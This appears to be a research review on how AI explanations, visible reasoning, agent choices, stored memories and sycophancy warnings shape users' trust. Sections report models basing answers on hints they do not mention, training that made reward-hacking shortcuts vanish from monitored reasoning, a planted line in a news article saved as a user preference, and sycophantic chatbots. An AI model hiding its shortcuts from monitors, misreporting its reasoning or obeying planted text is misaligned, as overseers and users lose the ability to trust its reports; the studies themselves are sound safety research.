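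*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared full reasoning, summaries and explanations written after the answer, when participants could not verify the solution. Full reasoning and explanations written after the answer both made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. Only a format called "dual explanation" helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Leaving the assistant's doubts in the text therefore does not guarantee that readers will use them.

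Even the tone of an explanation can influence people. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (Okoso, Yang and Baba, 2025), participants read AI-written arguments for controversial claims, such as that children should have homework, and then rated how much they agreed. Changing the tone from neutral to, for example, formal or humorous affected their ratings. Tone also affected how much people wanted to see a film and how likely they thought a defendant was to reoffend, but in those tasks the effect depended on characteristics such as age and personality.

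### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Some additions to an answer do help people reject it when it is wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 Americans eight difficult yes/no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer to each question from a fictional AI that was right half the time. Some answers came alone, and others came with a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, or both.

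The first two columns below show how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The third shows how often they were right overall. The last is a calculation of how often they would be right if they behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90 percent of the time.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy | Accuracy with a 90% assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
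| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. (People accepted bare answers more often when they were wrong because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so the false answer usually seemed more plausible.)

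Explanations may still be worth having when an assistant is nearly always right, as in the last column. People then lose more by rejecting good answers than by accepting bad ones, so the persuasive effect of an explanation mostly helps them. The calculation is rough, since people would probably treat a more accurate assistant differently. But it suggests that a developer needs to know how accurate the assistant is on the questions people ask it before choosing between these formats.

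Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source found the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. Even after opening a source, people accepted the wrong answer in most cases. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. An assistant that cites irrelevant or invented sources could seem more credible by citing them without giving the user any way to find the error.

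Adding an explanation or sources to a wrong answer raised participants' average confidence from 4.9 out of 7 to between 5.4 and 5.6, when they should have been unsure. Sources made people more confident on average even though they also led people to reject more wrong answers.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants accepted 70 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83 percent of those with consistent ones. This is consistent with the idea that showing reasoning helps users catch errors, but the contradictions occurred in only three questions and were not randomly assigned, so those questions may have been easier for other reasons.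 Because participants still accepted most of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, an assistant should not rely on users to notice contradictions. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight them.

### Does the text report what the system did?

Before that experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine took its explanations as a more or less accurate account of how it had reached its answers. Three who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this idea. One said that ChatGPT learned to produce text that looks like an explanation because people find such text useful.

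Reasoning is faithful if it reports how the system arrived at its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this in terms of how information gets from the prompt to the answer. In faithful reasoning, the information that determines the answer passes through the written reasoning. If some of it bypasses the written reasoning, the text may look sensible and match the answer but not show how the model reached it.

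Researchers often test for such shortcuts by planting a hint in the question, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the answer but doesn't appear in the reasoning, the reasoning is an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied this test to models trained to reason at length before answering. According to the summary in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), the models frequently based their answer on the hint without mentioning it.

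The details of the test affect what its score means. *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that a model answers correctly without help, and adds a hint that points to a wrong answer. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. Suppose a hint changes the answer on 40 questions, and the reasoning mentions the hint's influence on 10 of them. The faithfulness score is 10/40, or 25 percent.

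Some versions of the test count all the questions, including those where the hint made no difference. That can give a model credit for mentioning a hint it didn't use. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), which examines ways of altering a model's internal activity to make it mention such hints, warns that a model that mentions hints more often is not necessarily more faithful. The mentions may not reflect its actual reasoning, or the alteration may draw its attention to a misleading hint and make its answers worse.

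*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning also occurs in ordinary questions, without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives contradictory answers to a pair of questions, such as yes to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", and justifies each answer differently. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

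*Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison that also favoured reasoning models. That comparison used the user's own opinions as hints, so it tested whether the reasoning disclosed mirroring. It covered three reasoning models, all on multiple-choice questions with known answers. It is less clear how often an assistant's reasoning would disclose that it had followed the parent's leaning on whether to take the job.

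### Which steps mattered

Even when every step is relevant, a reader may be unable to tell which ones determined the answer. Du and colleagues measured this on mathematics problems. They stopped a model's reasoning after each step, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original final answer. A step that raises this share has a positive "advantage":

advantage of a step = chance of reaching the answer with the step − chance without it

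In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar sentences about a possible error. It first wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again, which changed nothing. Later it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of a particular point. This second step uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from 52 to 94 percent.

Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score. Training a model for the task helped a lot when the answer was wrong, but much less when it was right. The experiments used fairly small models and did not test human readers. Still, a user who checks two or three steps of a long text could easily pick ones that had no effect on the answer.

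Important steps were also rare. With extended reasoning switched on, the smallest model was on course for the right answer from start to finish in 61 percent of its responses, compared with 24 percent with it off. In those responses, the model would probably have reached the same answer by another route, so the route a user sees may be one of many. This does not mean the reasoning was useless, because the model also reasoned in each of the 50 continuations.

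### When training hides the shortcuts

A developer can accidentally make a model's reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing it as intended) was mistakenly applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from a small run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features typical of hacking became 26 percent more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

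If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought that the problem had more than halved, when it had grown. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence.

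Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports accidents at Anthropic similar to Google's. The Google run involved training tasks rather than advice to users, but a developer could create the same problem in an assistant. Suppose users dislike reading "the user seems to want a yes" in the displayed reasoning, and the developer trains the model to stop writing it. The model may learn to omit that sentence while still giving users the answer they seem to want.

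Some reasoning may never appear in words. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that OpenAI built its Astra model with a technique that does part of the reasoning inside the network, where people cannot read it. OpenAI researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. If developers use the technique more widely, the reasoning shown to users will cover less of what produced the answer.

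### Persuasion and misreporting need different remedies

Reporting the AI's reasoning more faithfully would not have solved the problem in the hiring experiment, because the AI had information only about education and experience and based its argument on that. Even a perfectly accurate report could have persuaded participants to give the personality score too little weight.

Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful. A reader can check each step of a mathematical proof, and the proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. The parent can check the childcare sum in the same way. Kim and colleagues distinguish between explaining why an answer is correct and explaining how the system produced it. When the user can check the answer, the first kind of explanation is often enough.

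Faithfulness matters when the user wants to know what influenced the advice. A lender may want to know whether the model would have approved a rejected applicant if she were a man, and the parent may want to know whether the assistant favours the promotion only because they sounded keen on it. The assistant's stated reasons could all be true, like the one-sided facts about childcare, and still not show what influenced the advice.

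A developer can look for this kind of misreporting with a version of the hint test, comparing the assistant's answers with and without the parent's remark. The assistant could then tell the parent how much the remark affects its advice, which is more informative than the reasoning itself. To find out whether seeing the reasoning makes people too willing to accept answers, the developer has to compare how many right and wrong answers they accept with and without the reasoning.

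## Showing the choices an agent made on the user's behalf

An agent can reason soundly, report its reasoning faithfully and still produce the wrong result for the person who asked. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children aged seven to nine and six adults. The agent finds a price, the teacher checks it against the website, and the agent buys the tickets. The teacher has to pay a surcharge at the door because the agent assumed that all the children lived in the state.

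The teacher mentioned ages because children's tickets usually cost less, but didn't know that residence mattered. A request like this is underspecified, meaning it leaves open something that affects the result. The agent can ask about it or guess, but if it guesses, it makes a choice for the user without asking. A more capable agent would not necessarily guess better, since only the teacher knew where the children lived.

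### The choices hidden in one request

Suppose a researcher gives an agent data from a survey of married people and asks whether having children affects how often people have affairs. Before it can produce a number, the agent has to settle at least five questions that the request leaves open.

| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Whether a person had any affair | How many affairs they had |
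| Happiness of the marriage | Adjust for it | Leave it out |
| Length of the marriage | Adjust for it | Leave it out |
| People married for less than a year | Include them | Exclude them |
| Unanswered survey questions | Drop those people | Estimate the missing answers |

A competent analyst studying how having children affects infidelity could defend either adjusting for marital happiness or ignoring it, but the choice can change the result. If unhappy couples have fewer children and more affairs, an analysis that ignores happiness will make children seem to prevent affairs. But if having children makes some marriages less happy, adjusting for happiness removes part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

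An analysis that involves five choices with two options each can be done in 32 ways. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used nine analyses of one question, based on specifications by expert analysts, and the estimated effect ranged from negative to positive. They picked the question because its analyses disagreed, so the results for many other questions will be less sensitive to such choices. Still, if an agent runs one analysis and reports one number with working code, the reader can't tell whether other analyses would agree.

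The more choices an agent makes for a user, the more likely it is that at least one won't suit them. If an agent makes 12 independent guesses, each with a 90 percent chance of suiting the user, the chance that all 12 do is 28 percent (0.9 to the power of 12).

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell et al., 2026) tested whether agents mention such guesses. The researchers took 51 prediction tasks, such as forecasting demand for shared bikes, and renamed the column the agent had to predict. They then added a second, equally plausible column and reworded the request so that it could mean either. Five agents predicted the wrong column in 39 to 63 percent of these tasks, about what coin flips would produce, and never pointed out the ambiguity, although the researchers had not forbidden them to do so. Real requests usually contain more clues, so agents should guess right more often.

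The path an agent takes can also depend on its setup. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that giving agents different personas was enough to make them reach different, often opposite, conclusions from the same data and question. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also finds that AI analysts with different models or personas reach different but defensible conclusions.

### Showing what the other options would have given

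Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that puts alternative analyses beside the agent's result. Their 48 participants were novice analysts who knew some statistics but could not easily have produced the alternatives themselves. Each worked on two questions, the one about affairs and one about whether group size affects which capuchin monkeys win fights. For each, they gave a best estimate and a range of plausible values, reviewed the AI's work, and then gave both again.

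For one question, participants saw a single analysis, always the one with the lowest or highest result. For the other, they saw three or nine analyses, with a chart of the results and a grid of the choices behind each one. Both displays listed the choices, the reasons for them and the code, so the comparison tests whether showing alternative analyses adds anything to a list of what the agent did.

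| Effect of showing several analyses | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice on an extreme result | −0.28 | −0.41 to −0.15 |
| Time spent reviewing | +138 seconds | 103 to 173 |
| Mental load from the task's complexity (1–9 scale) | +0.67 | 0.24 to 1.09 |
| Mental load from the presentation (1–9 scale) | +0.41 | 0.01 to 0.80 |
| Productive mental effort (1–9 scale) | +0.18 | −0.15 to 0.51 |
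| Width of the plausible range (share of the scale) | +0.02 | −0.02 to 0.05 |

The weight of advice fell by 0.63 standard deviations, a large effect. Suppose a participant first guesses 0 and the agent reports 100. If they would have moved to 60 after seeing only that result, they would move to only about 32 after also seeing the alternatives. Participants' final estimates were also closer to the median of the nine results.

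The design made a large effect likely because the result people saw was extreme. An agent's result will often be near the middle of the range, so a reader who accepts it will have little to correct. Moving towards the only available result is also reasonable for someone who cannot know that it is extreme. None of the nine analyses was the correct one, so the experiment shows that seeing alternatives reduces deference, but not that it makes estimates more accurate. The researchers also departed from their registered plan by removing outliers from this measure.

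Participants who saw several analyses hardly widened the range of values they considered plausible. The researchers had expected them to become less certain, since the results disagreed even about the direction of the effect. In their comments, seven participants said they had widened their range, but five had settled on the median and four had looked for the single correct analysis. Some participants therefore seem to have replaced the agent's answer with another single answer, without taking in how much the result depended on the method.

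Results for three and nine analyses were similar. People who saw nine gave the extremes slightly less weight (by 0.08), took 26 seconds longer and reported slightly less productive effort, but with only 24 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that showing a small sample of analyses may be a good compromise. However, their three analyses had the lowest, median and highest results, and a developer has to run all nine to know which those are. Three picked at random would include both extremes only one time in 12.

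Participants seldom thought of alternatives on their own. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific variable or model, and another ten wanted to change the variables or models but didn't say how. This may help explain why the practitioners in the causal-inference trial so often accepted the agent's preferred method. A note such as "I adjusted for marital happiness" helps only readers who know why someone might not adjust for it.

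The experiment doesn't show whether naming the alternatives would have been enough, because participants who saw the alternatives also saw their results. People had also specified the analyses, whereas an agent that generates its own alternatives could include some that no expert would defend or leave out an important one.

### Flagging choices while the agent works

A user who learns only at the end that an agent guessed wrong may have to run it again. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, interviewed 12 people who use agents daily about what they do while an agent is working. Ten often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped a run because the agent was "looking at the wrong folder". But most found the log of the agent's work too hard to follow. Eleven switched to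 other work while they waited, and seven mentioned using their phones or social media.

Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent's window. A second language model reads the agent's work as it appears and writes short cards about choices the user's request did not specify. If someone asks for a tool to organise a shared dinner, a card might show that the agent picked a formula for the number of dishes per guest. Other cards suggest ideas to explore. The user can ask questions or draft the next instruction in the panel, but the panel can't change the agent's work.

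Sixteen employees of a large technology company tried it. Half made short videos and half built small web tools, and each person did one task with Sidecar and a similar one without it. Without Sidecar they spent 35 percent of their waiting time on other browser tabs, compared with 13 percent with it. Their median ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, were:

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
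| Attention felt fragmented | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Made progress while waiting | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The panel produced 54 cards about choices and 58 suggestions, and participants opened 40 percent of them. While the agent was still working, six participants discovered a choice they did not want, and one interrupted the run because of a card. This is the most direct evidence that cards can help users correct an agent in time.

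A card also has to concern a choice the user wants to make. One designer saw cards about an algorithm, which she was happy to leave to the agent, but she wanted to know where it "got this spacing or this font from". Another participant felt they were deciding small things at the same time as big ones. Part of the extra mental demand came from thinking about the task, which people welcomed, and part came from working out how the cards related to the agent's work.

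Pu and colleagues tested the whole panel, so the effects may come from the chat instead of the cards. The figures for alternatives are ratings, not counts of ideas. Five participants said novelty contributed to their interest. The results also don't show how many choices the cards missed or whether the finished videos and tools suited people better.

### Choices based on what the assistant remembers

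An agent can also fill a gap with something it has stored about the user. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this on 100 everyday questions in 25 fields, varying only the assistant's notes about the person asking. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. With neutral notes, one model wrote 333 words, beginning with a warning never to run the generator indoors or in an attached garage. With a note that the user wanted very short answers and no warnings, it replied "Under an eave or awning." That answer may be accurate, but it leaves out the danger of carbon monoxide.

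Such a note can come from the user, from the model's inference or from somebody else. Cahyono put one line addressed to AI assistants in a news article that the user asked the model to summarise. Two of the five models saved the line as the user's own preference every time.

The table shows how often the models left out at least one critical point. For 20 questions that depend on personal values, such as whether to travel by train or plane with two young children, it also shows how often they picked an option without explaining the trade-off. With neutral notes, models picked an option in at most 3 percent of answers.

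| Model | Critical point missing, neutral notes | Critical point missing, "prefers short, simple answers" | Chose for the user, "prefers short, simple answers" | Chose for the user, planted note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 38% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 33% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 10% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 3% | 0% |

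When the stored preference for short answers led a model to drop a critical point, the answer gave no sign of the omission in 78 to 96 percent of cases. Short answers can include such points. With the same preference stored, Gemini once fitted the warning about keeping the generator at a distance into 23 words.

Cahyono then tried two remedies on a harder version, in which the notes described the user as anxious and fond of brevity and the user also asked to "keep it simple". The first told the model to keep important information and admit any omissions, which cut silent omissions to between 2 and 8 percent of answers. But much of the content was still missing. Gemini left out a critical point in 58 percent of answers, down from 68. A user who reads that some details are missing doesn't learn that one of them is carbon monoxide. The second remedy had the model list the essential points before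 it saw the notes about the user, then write the answer. This restored more of the content in four of the five models and reduced how often DeepSeek chose for the user from 60 to 15 percent of answers.

The study shows what assistants leave out but not how people respond, because two language models graded the answers and no users took part. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 participants ranked three shares, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking fixed in advance, and ranked them again. When the AI fitted its arguments to the participant's background and values, 59 percent changed their ranking, compared with 35 percent when it did not, although the facts and the recommendation were the same.

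Participants noticed this personalisation and felt more influenced by it, but did not rate the AI any differently. A notice that an answer is "personalised for you" might change little, because these participants already knew this. Users could learn more from a notice that names the stored preference and its effect, such as "I left out two safety warnings because you once asked for short answers".

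### Choices about what a priority means

A user can state a priority without making clear how the agent should apply it. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (Sharma and Suchdev, 2026) tested two agents, one using a model from OpenAI and the other a model from Anthropic. Both searched the web and wrote reports comparing Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. Some prompts asked for special attention to either long-term growth or resilience, and others gave no priority. In 36 runs, neither agent asked what the priority meant.

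Of the 24 reports that were given a priority, 21 focused on it, so a user would have thought the agent had followed the request. But the agents judged growth differently. In the reports that ranked the companies on growth, OpenAI's agents weighed it against risk or predictability and favoured Microsoft, while Anthropic's looked at how fast each company was growing and favoured Alphabet. For resilience, all nine reports that named a stronger company named Microsoft, though for partly different reasons.

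Six runs per prompt are too few to estimate how often this happens, and because the agents also differed in their search tools and settings, the difference may not come from the models. A user can check a growth rate against its citation, but the citation doesn't show whether growth rate was the right test. An agent could say in one sentence that it compared the companies on growth rate, and add that weighing growth against risk would have favoured the other company.

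### Asking before starting

The agent could instead ask the user. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested this on real software problems with some details removed. Their system separates spotting missing information from writing code. It solved 69.4 percent of the tasks, compared with 61.2 percent for an ordinary single agent, and nearly matched agents that had full instructions.

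Edwards and Schuster found that their system mostly saved its questions for the harder tasks. However, a later paper, *CONTRA* (2026), reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask, including theirs, often miss necessary questions. Stoisser and colleagues found that letting agents ask one question recovered much of the performance lost to ambiguity. But when the instructions encouraged questions, agents also asked about requests that were already clear, and when the instructions discouraged questions, they went back to guessing silently.

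Agents also have to ask early enough. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a detail from the instructions, either the goal (what to produce) or an input (which data to use), and supplied it at a set point in the run. The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded on tasks of 6 to 20 actions.

| When the agent got the missing detail | Goal missing | Input missing |
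|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

On tasks this short, 10 percent of the way through means after the first action or two. By the middle of the run, learning the goal helped little because the agent had already built on its guess. Some of these figures rest on few tasks, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single number. When agents could ask at any point, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may time their questions better.

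The same timing matters for cards. A card about the goal needs to appear almost immediately. If it appears later, the user should restart the agent instead of correcting it partway.

An assistant's questions also affect how people treat its answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, in *Is That Clear?*. Each scenario listed three firm requirements, such as installation within a week. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Each participant then received one sound answer and two that each broke a requirement, for instance by recommending a self-install lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

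Participants who had answered the assistant's questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing its answer, compared with 81 seconds for those who had been asked nothing. They accepted 52 percent of flawed answers unchanged, compared with 39 percent in the other group. They also accepted more of the sound answers (76 percent, compared with 61). Some of that increase is a benefit, because the questions had covered preferences that people would otherwise have had to raise afterwards. The questions made people more likely to accept the assistant's answers in general, but no better at telling good ones from bad.

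Acceptance also depended on where the flaw was. Participants who had answered questions accepted 60 percent of flawed answers when the flaw was in a part the questions had covered, but 43 percent when it was elsewhere. They seem to have regarded the subjects they had discussed as settled, although they had discussed only their preference and not the requirement. They felt that the assistant understood them better, but did not trust it detectably more. Because the answers also followed the preferences participants had just stated, the experiment can't separate the effect of following them from the effect of the questions themselves.

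### Matching the design to the choice

An agent should ask first when it can foresee the choice, the user can answer easily, and a wrong guess would be hard to undo. Aquarium tickets are one example. Another is the parent's email to the employer, because by the time the parent learned that the agent had asked for a week's delay, it would be too late to change the request. When the agent asks, it should also check the related requirements itself, because the user is now less likely to check them.

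Showing alternatives afterwards suits work that the agent can repeat with little effort, because comparing the results shows which choices matter. The researcher who asks about affairs can't say in advance whether the treatment of unanswered survey questions will change the conclusion, so asking about it would only interrupt them. An agent could run the analysis, then repeat it with one choice changed each time. For the choices in the table, that takes five extra analyses instead of the 31 needed to cover every combination. If only the adjustment for marital happiness reverses the result, the agent can report that choice and leave the rest in an appendix. This method would miss cases where two choices matter only in combination.

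Cards shown during the run are useful for choices that nobody could foresee but that later work will build on, such as the structure of a web tool. They only work if the user is there to read them, so someone who delegates a task to do something else would gain nothing from Sidecar. A question that pauses the agent might serve that user better.

Nobody has tested the three designs against one another. Zheng and colleagues compared questions with no questions, Pu and colleagues compared a panel with no panel, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared several analyses with one. Their tasks and measures differ too much to rank the designs. A direct test would give everyone the same task and the same firm requirements, and have the agent make the same wrong guesses in every group. It would then count how many wrong guesses people corrected, how many correct ones they overturned, and how long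 they took.

Some narrower comparisons are missing too. One would show people the alternatives without their results, which takes much less work. Another would add a list of unchecked assumptions after the assistant's questions, to see whether the list restores the scrutiny that the questions reduced. Nobody has tested whether users who learn that a stored preference shaped an answer then ask for what the answer left out.

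## Warning users that the assistant tends to agree with them

Adding a warning above the chat window is much easier than building a less sycophantic model, and legislators have begun to propose such warnings. But a warning can help only if users would otherwise fail to notice that the assistant tends to agree with them, and can correct for it once they know.

### What users notice and what they miss

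Users can tell when an assistant is validating them. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial in which people discussed personal topics with a validating, a neutral or a challenging AI. Participants' ratings confirmed that the three versions behaved differently.

Users can more easily notice that an assistant agrees with them than tell that it agrees more than the facts warrant. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research by Noshin and colleagues that found users are unlikely to notice sycophancy as it happens. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, participants trusted the most agreeable version of the model about as much as the ordinary one. On a benchmark where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the most agreeable version was right only 8.7 percent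 of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the ordinary one. However, the participants were discussing opinions, so they had little chance to catch the model giving up a correct answer.

Excessive agreement is hard to notice because agreement is often deserved. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) treats validation as a matter of degree that becomes a problem only when there is too much of it. To judge whether there is too much, people need to know how well they behaved, which may be what they asked the assistant. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates several facets of sycophancy and finds that people associate excitement, but not obsequiousness, with good qualities in an AI. Users may therefore be wary of grovelling but mistake an enthusiastic endorsement for good conversation.

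### An experiment with four banners

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a warning makes up for this. Each of their 2,610 participants discussed a conflict from their own life, such as one about excluding someone, with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable, and not to suggest any action, such as an apology, unless the user asked about one.

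All four groups used the same chatbot, and only the banner above the conversation differed. The first group had no banner. The second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." The third saw a warning that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being. The banner stayed on the screen throughout the conversation.

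Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and their own part in the conflict. The table gives the effects on their opinion of the chatbot, compared with no banner, in standard deviations (d).

| Opinion of the chatbot | Agreement warning | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
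| Feeling understood, validated and cared for | No clear change | No clear change |

These effects are small. A d of −0.18 means that if you randomly picked one person who saw the warning and one who didn't, the one who saw it would trust the chatbot less about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the warning made no difference. Some of the effects are also uncertain. Under the shorter warning, the drops in perceived objectivity and in trust in the chatbot's performance were barely statistically significant, and the researchers tested several outcomes, which makes chance findings more likely.

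The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. Participants probably already knew they were talking to an AI, so it gave them no new information. A label can fail even when it does inform people. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read persuasive messages about public policies. Most believed the label, which named either an AI or a human expert as the writer, but it made no difference to how much the messages changed their views.

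### Which effects the experiment rules out

None of the banners clearly changed how strongly participants felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. This could mean that the warnings had no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. To distinguish between these possibilities, Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that a benefit of less than d = 0.15 would be too small to matter. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, that would be about a fifth of a point.

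They then looked at the 95 percent confidence interval around each estimate, which is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. A benefit is a negative number for feeling in the right and a positive number for willingness to repair. If even the most favourable end of the interval is a benefit of less than 0.15, the result counts as evidence that the banner has no meaningful benefit. If the whole interval is on the beneficial side of zero, the banner works. Any other result leaves the question open.

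| Outcome and banner | Estimate | 95% interval | Benefit of 0.15 ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the right: plain AI banner | −0.05 | −0.15 to +0.06 | Borderline |
| In the right: agreement warning | −0.08 | −0.19 to +0.03 | No |
| In the right: warning plus harms | −0.09 | −0.20 to +0.02 | No |
| Repair: plain AI banner | +0.03 | −0.08 to +0.14 | Yes |
| Repair: agreement warning | +0.06 | −0.05 to +0.17 | No |
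| Repair: warning plus harms | −0.01 | −0.12 to +0.09 | Yes |

Only two of the six results clearly rule out a benefit of that size, and both concern willingness to repair. The data therefore support the claim that warnings do not reliably reduce the chatbot's influence, but not the stronger claim that they do not reduce it at all. The stronger claim is especially doubtful for feeling in the right, where both warnings may have helped a little.

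The contrast between opinion and influence is also less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The longer warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and participants' sense of being in the right by 0.09. Only one of these effects is statistically significant, but they are nearly the same size.

Even if people's opinions of the chatbot shape their judgments, the experiment could easily have missed the effect. Suppose that when perceived objectivity falls by one standard deviation, people's feeling of being in the right falls by half of one. A drop of 0.11 standard deviations in perceived objectivity would then reduce that feeling by only 0.055. An 80 percent chance of detecting that reduction would require about 5,200 people per group, and this experiment had about 650.

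Still, the warnings do not solve the problem. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, an endorsing chatbot left people feeling 1.04 points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than a disapproving one did. With the same 1.5-point spread, the largest benefit in the table's intervals for that outcome, 0.20, is about 0.3 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues report a similar result from Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), which found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI produces in political discussions. The failure is therefore not limited to personal quarrels, where people may have more reason to defend themselves.

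### Why the warnings might not work

One proposed explanation is that sycophancy works by making people feel understood, which a warning doesn't prevent. The banner results fit this, since both warnings lowered trust but didn't change how understood people felt. Studies by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues show how strong this feeling can be. After discussing a personal situation, people rated a sycophantic AI higher than a neutral one for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for recognising their strengths (by 0.73), but not for practical advice or new perspectives.

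In the three-week trial of 1,364 participants, those who used the sycophantic AI became nearly as inclined to take personal questions to it as to close friends and family. Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59 percent of the difference from the neutral AI, but the researchers did not vary that feeling directly, so they cannot be sure it was the cause. Greater certainty did not account for the difference, since participants with the sycophantic AI were, on average, no more certain of their views than those with the neutral one.

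Feeling understood explains fairly well why people return to a sycophantic assistant, but it is much less clear that it explains why they accept the assistant's judgment. Cheng and colleagues found that making replies that sided with the user warmer did not detectably increase their influence. This counts against the second explanation, though a cool reply that takes someone's side may also make them feel understood.

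Another explanation is that people accept the warning in general but believe they earned the praise they received. The banner warned of agreement "even when you are wrong", so people who think they were right, including those who most need the warning, can believe it and still conclude that it doesn't apply to them. Ibrahim and colleagues connect this with the third-person effect, people's tendency to think that a bias affects others more than themselves.

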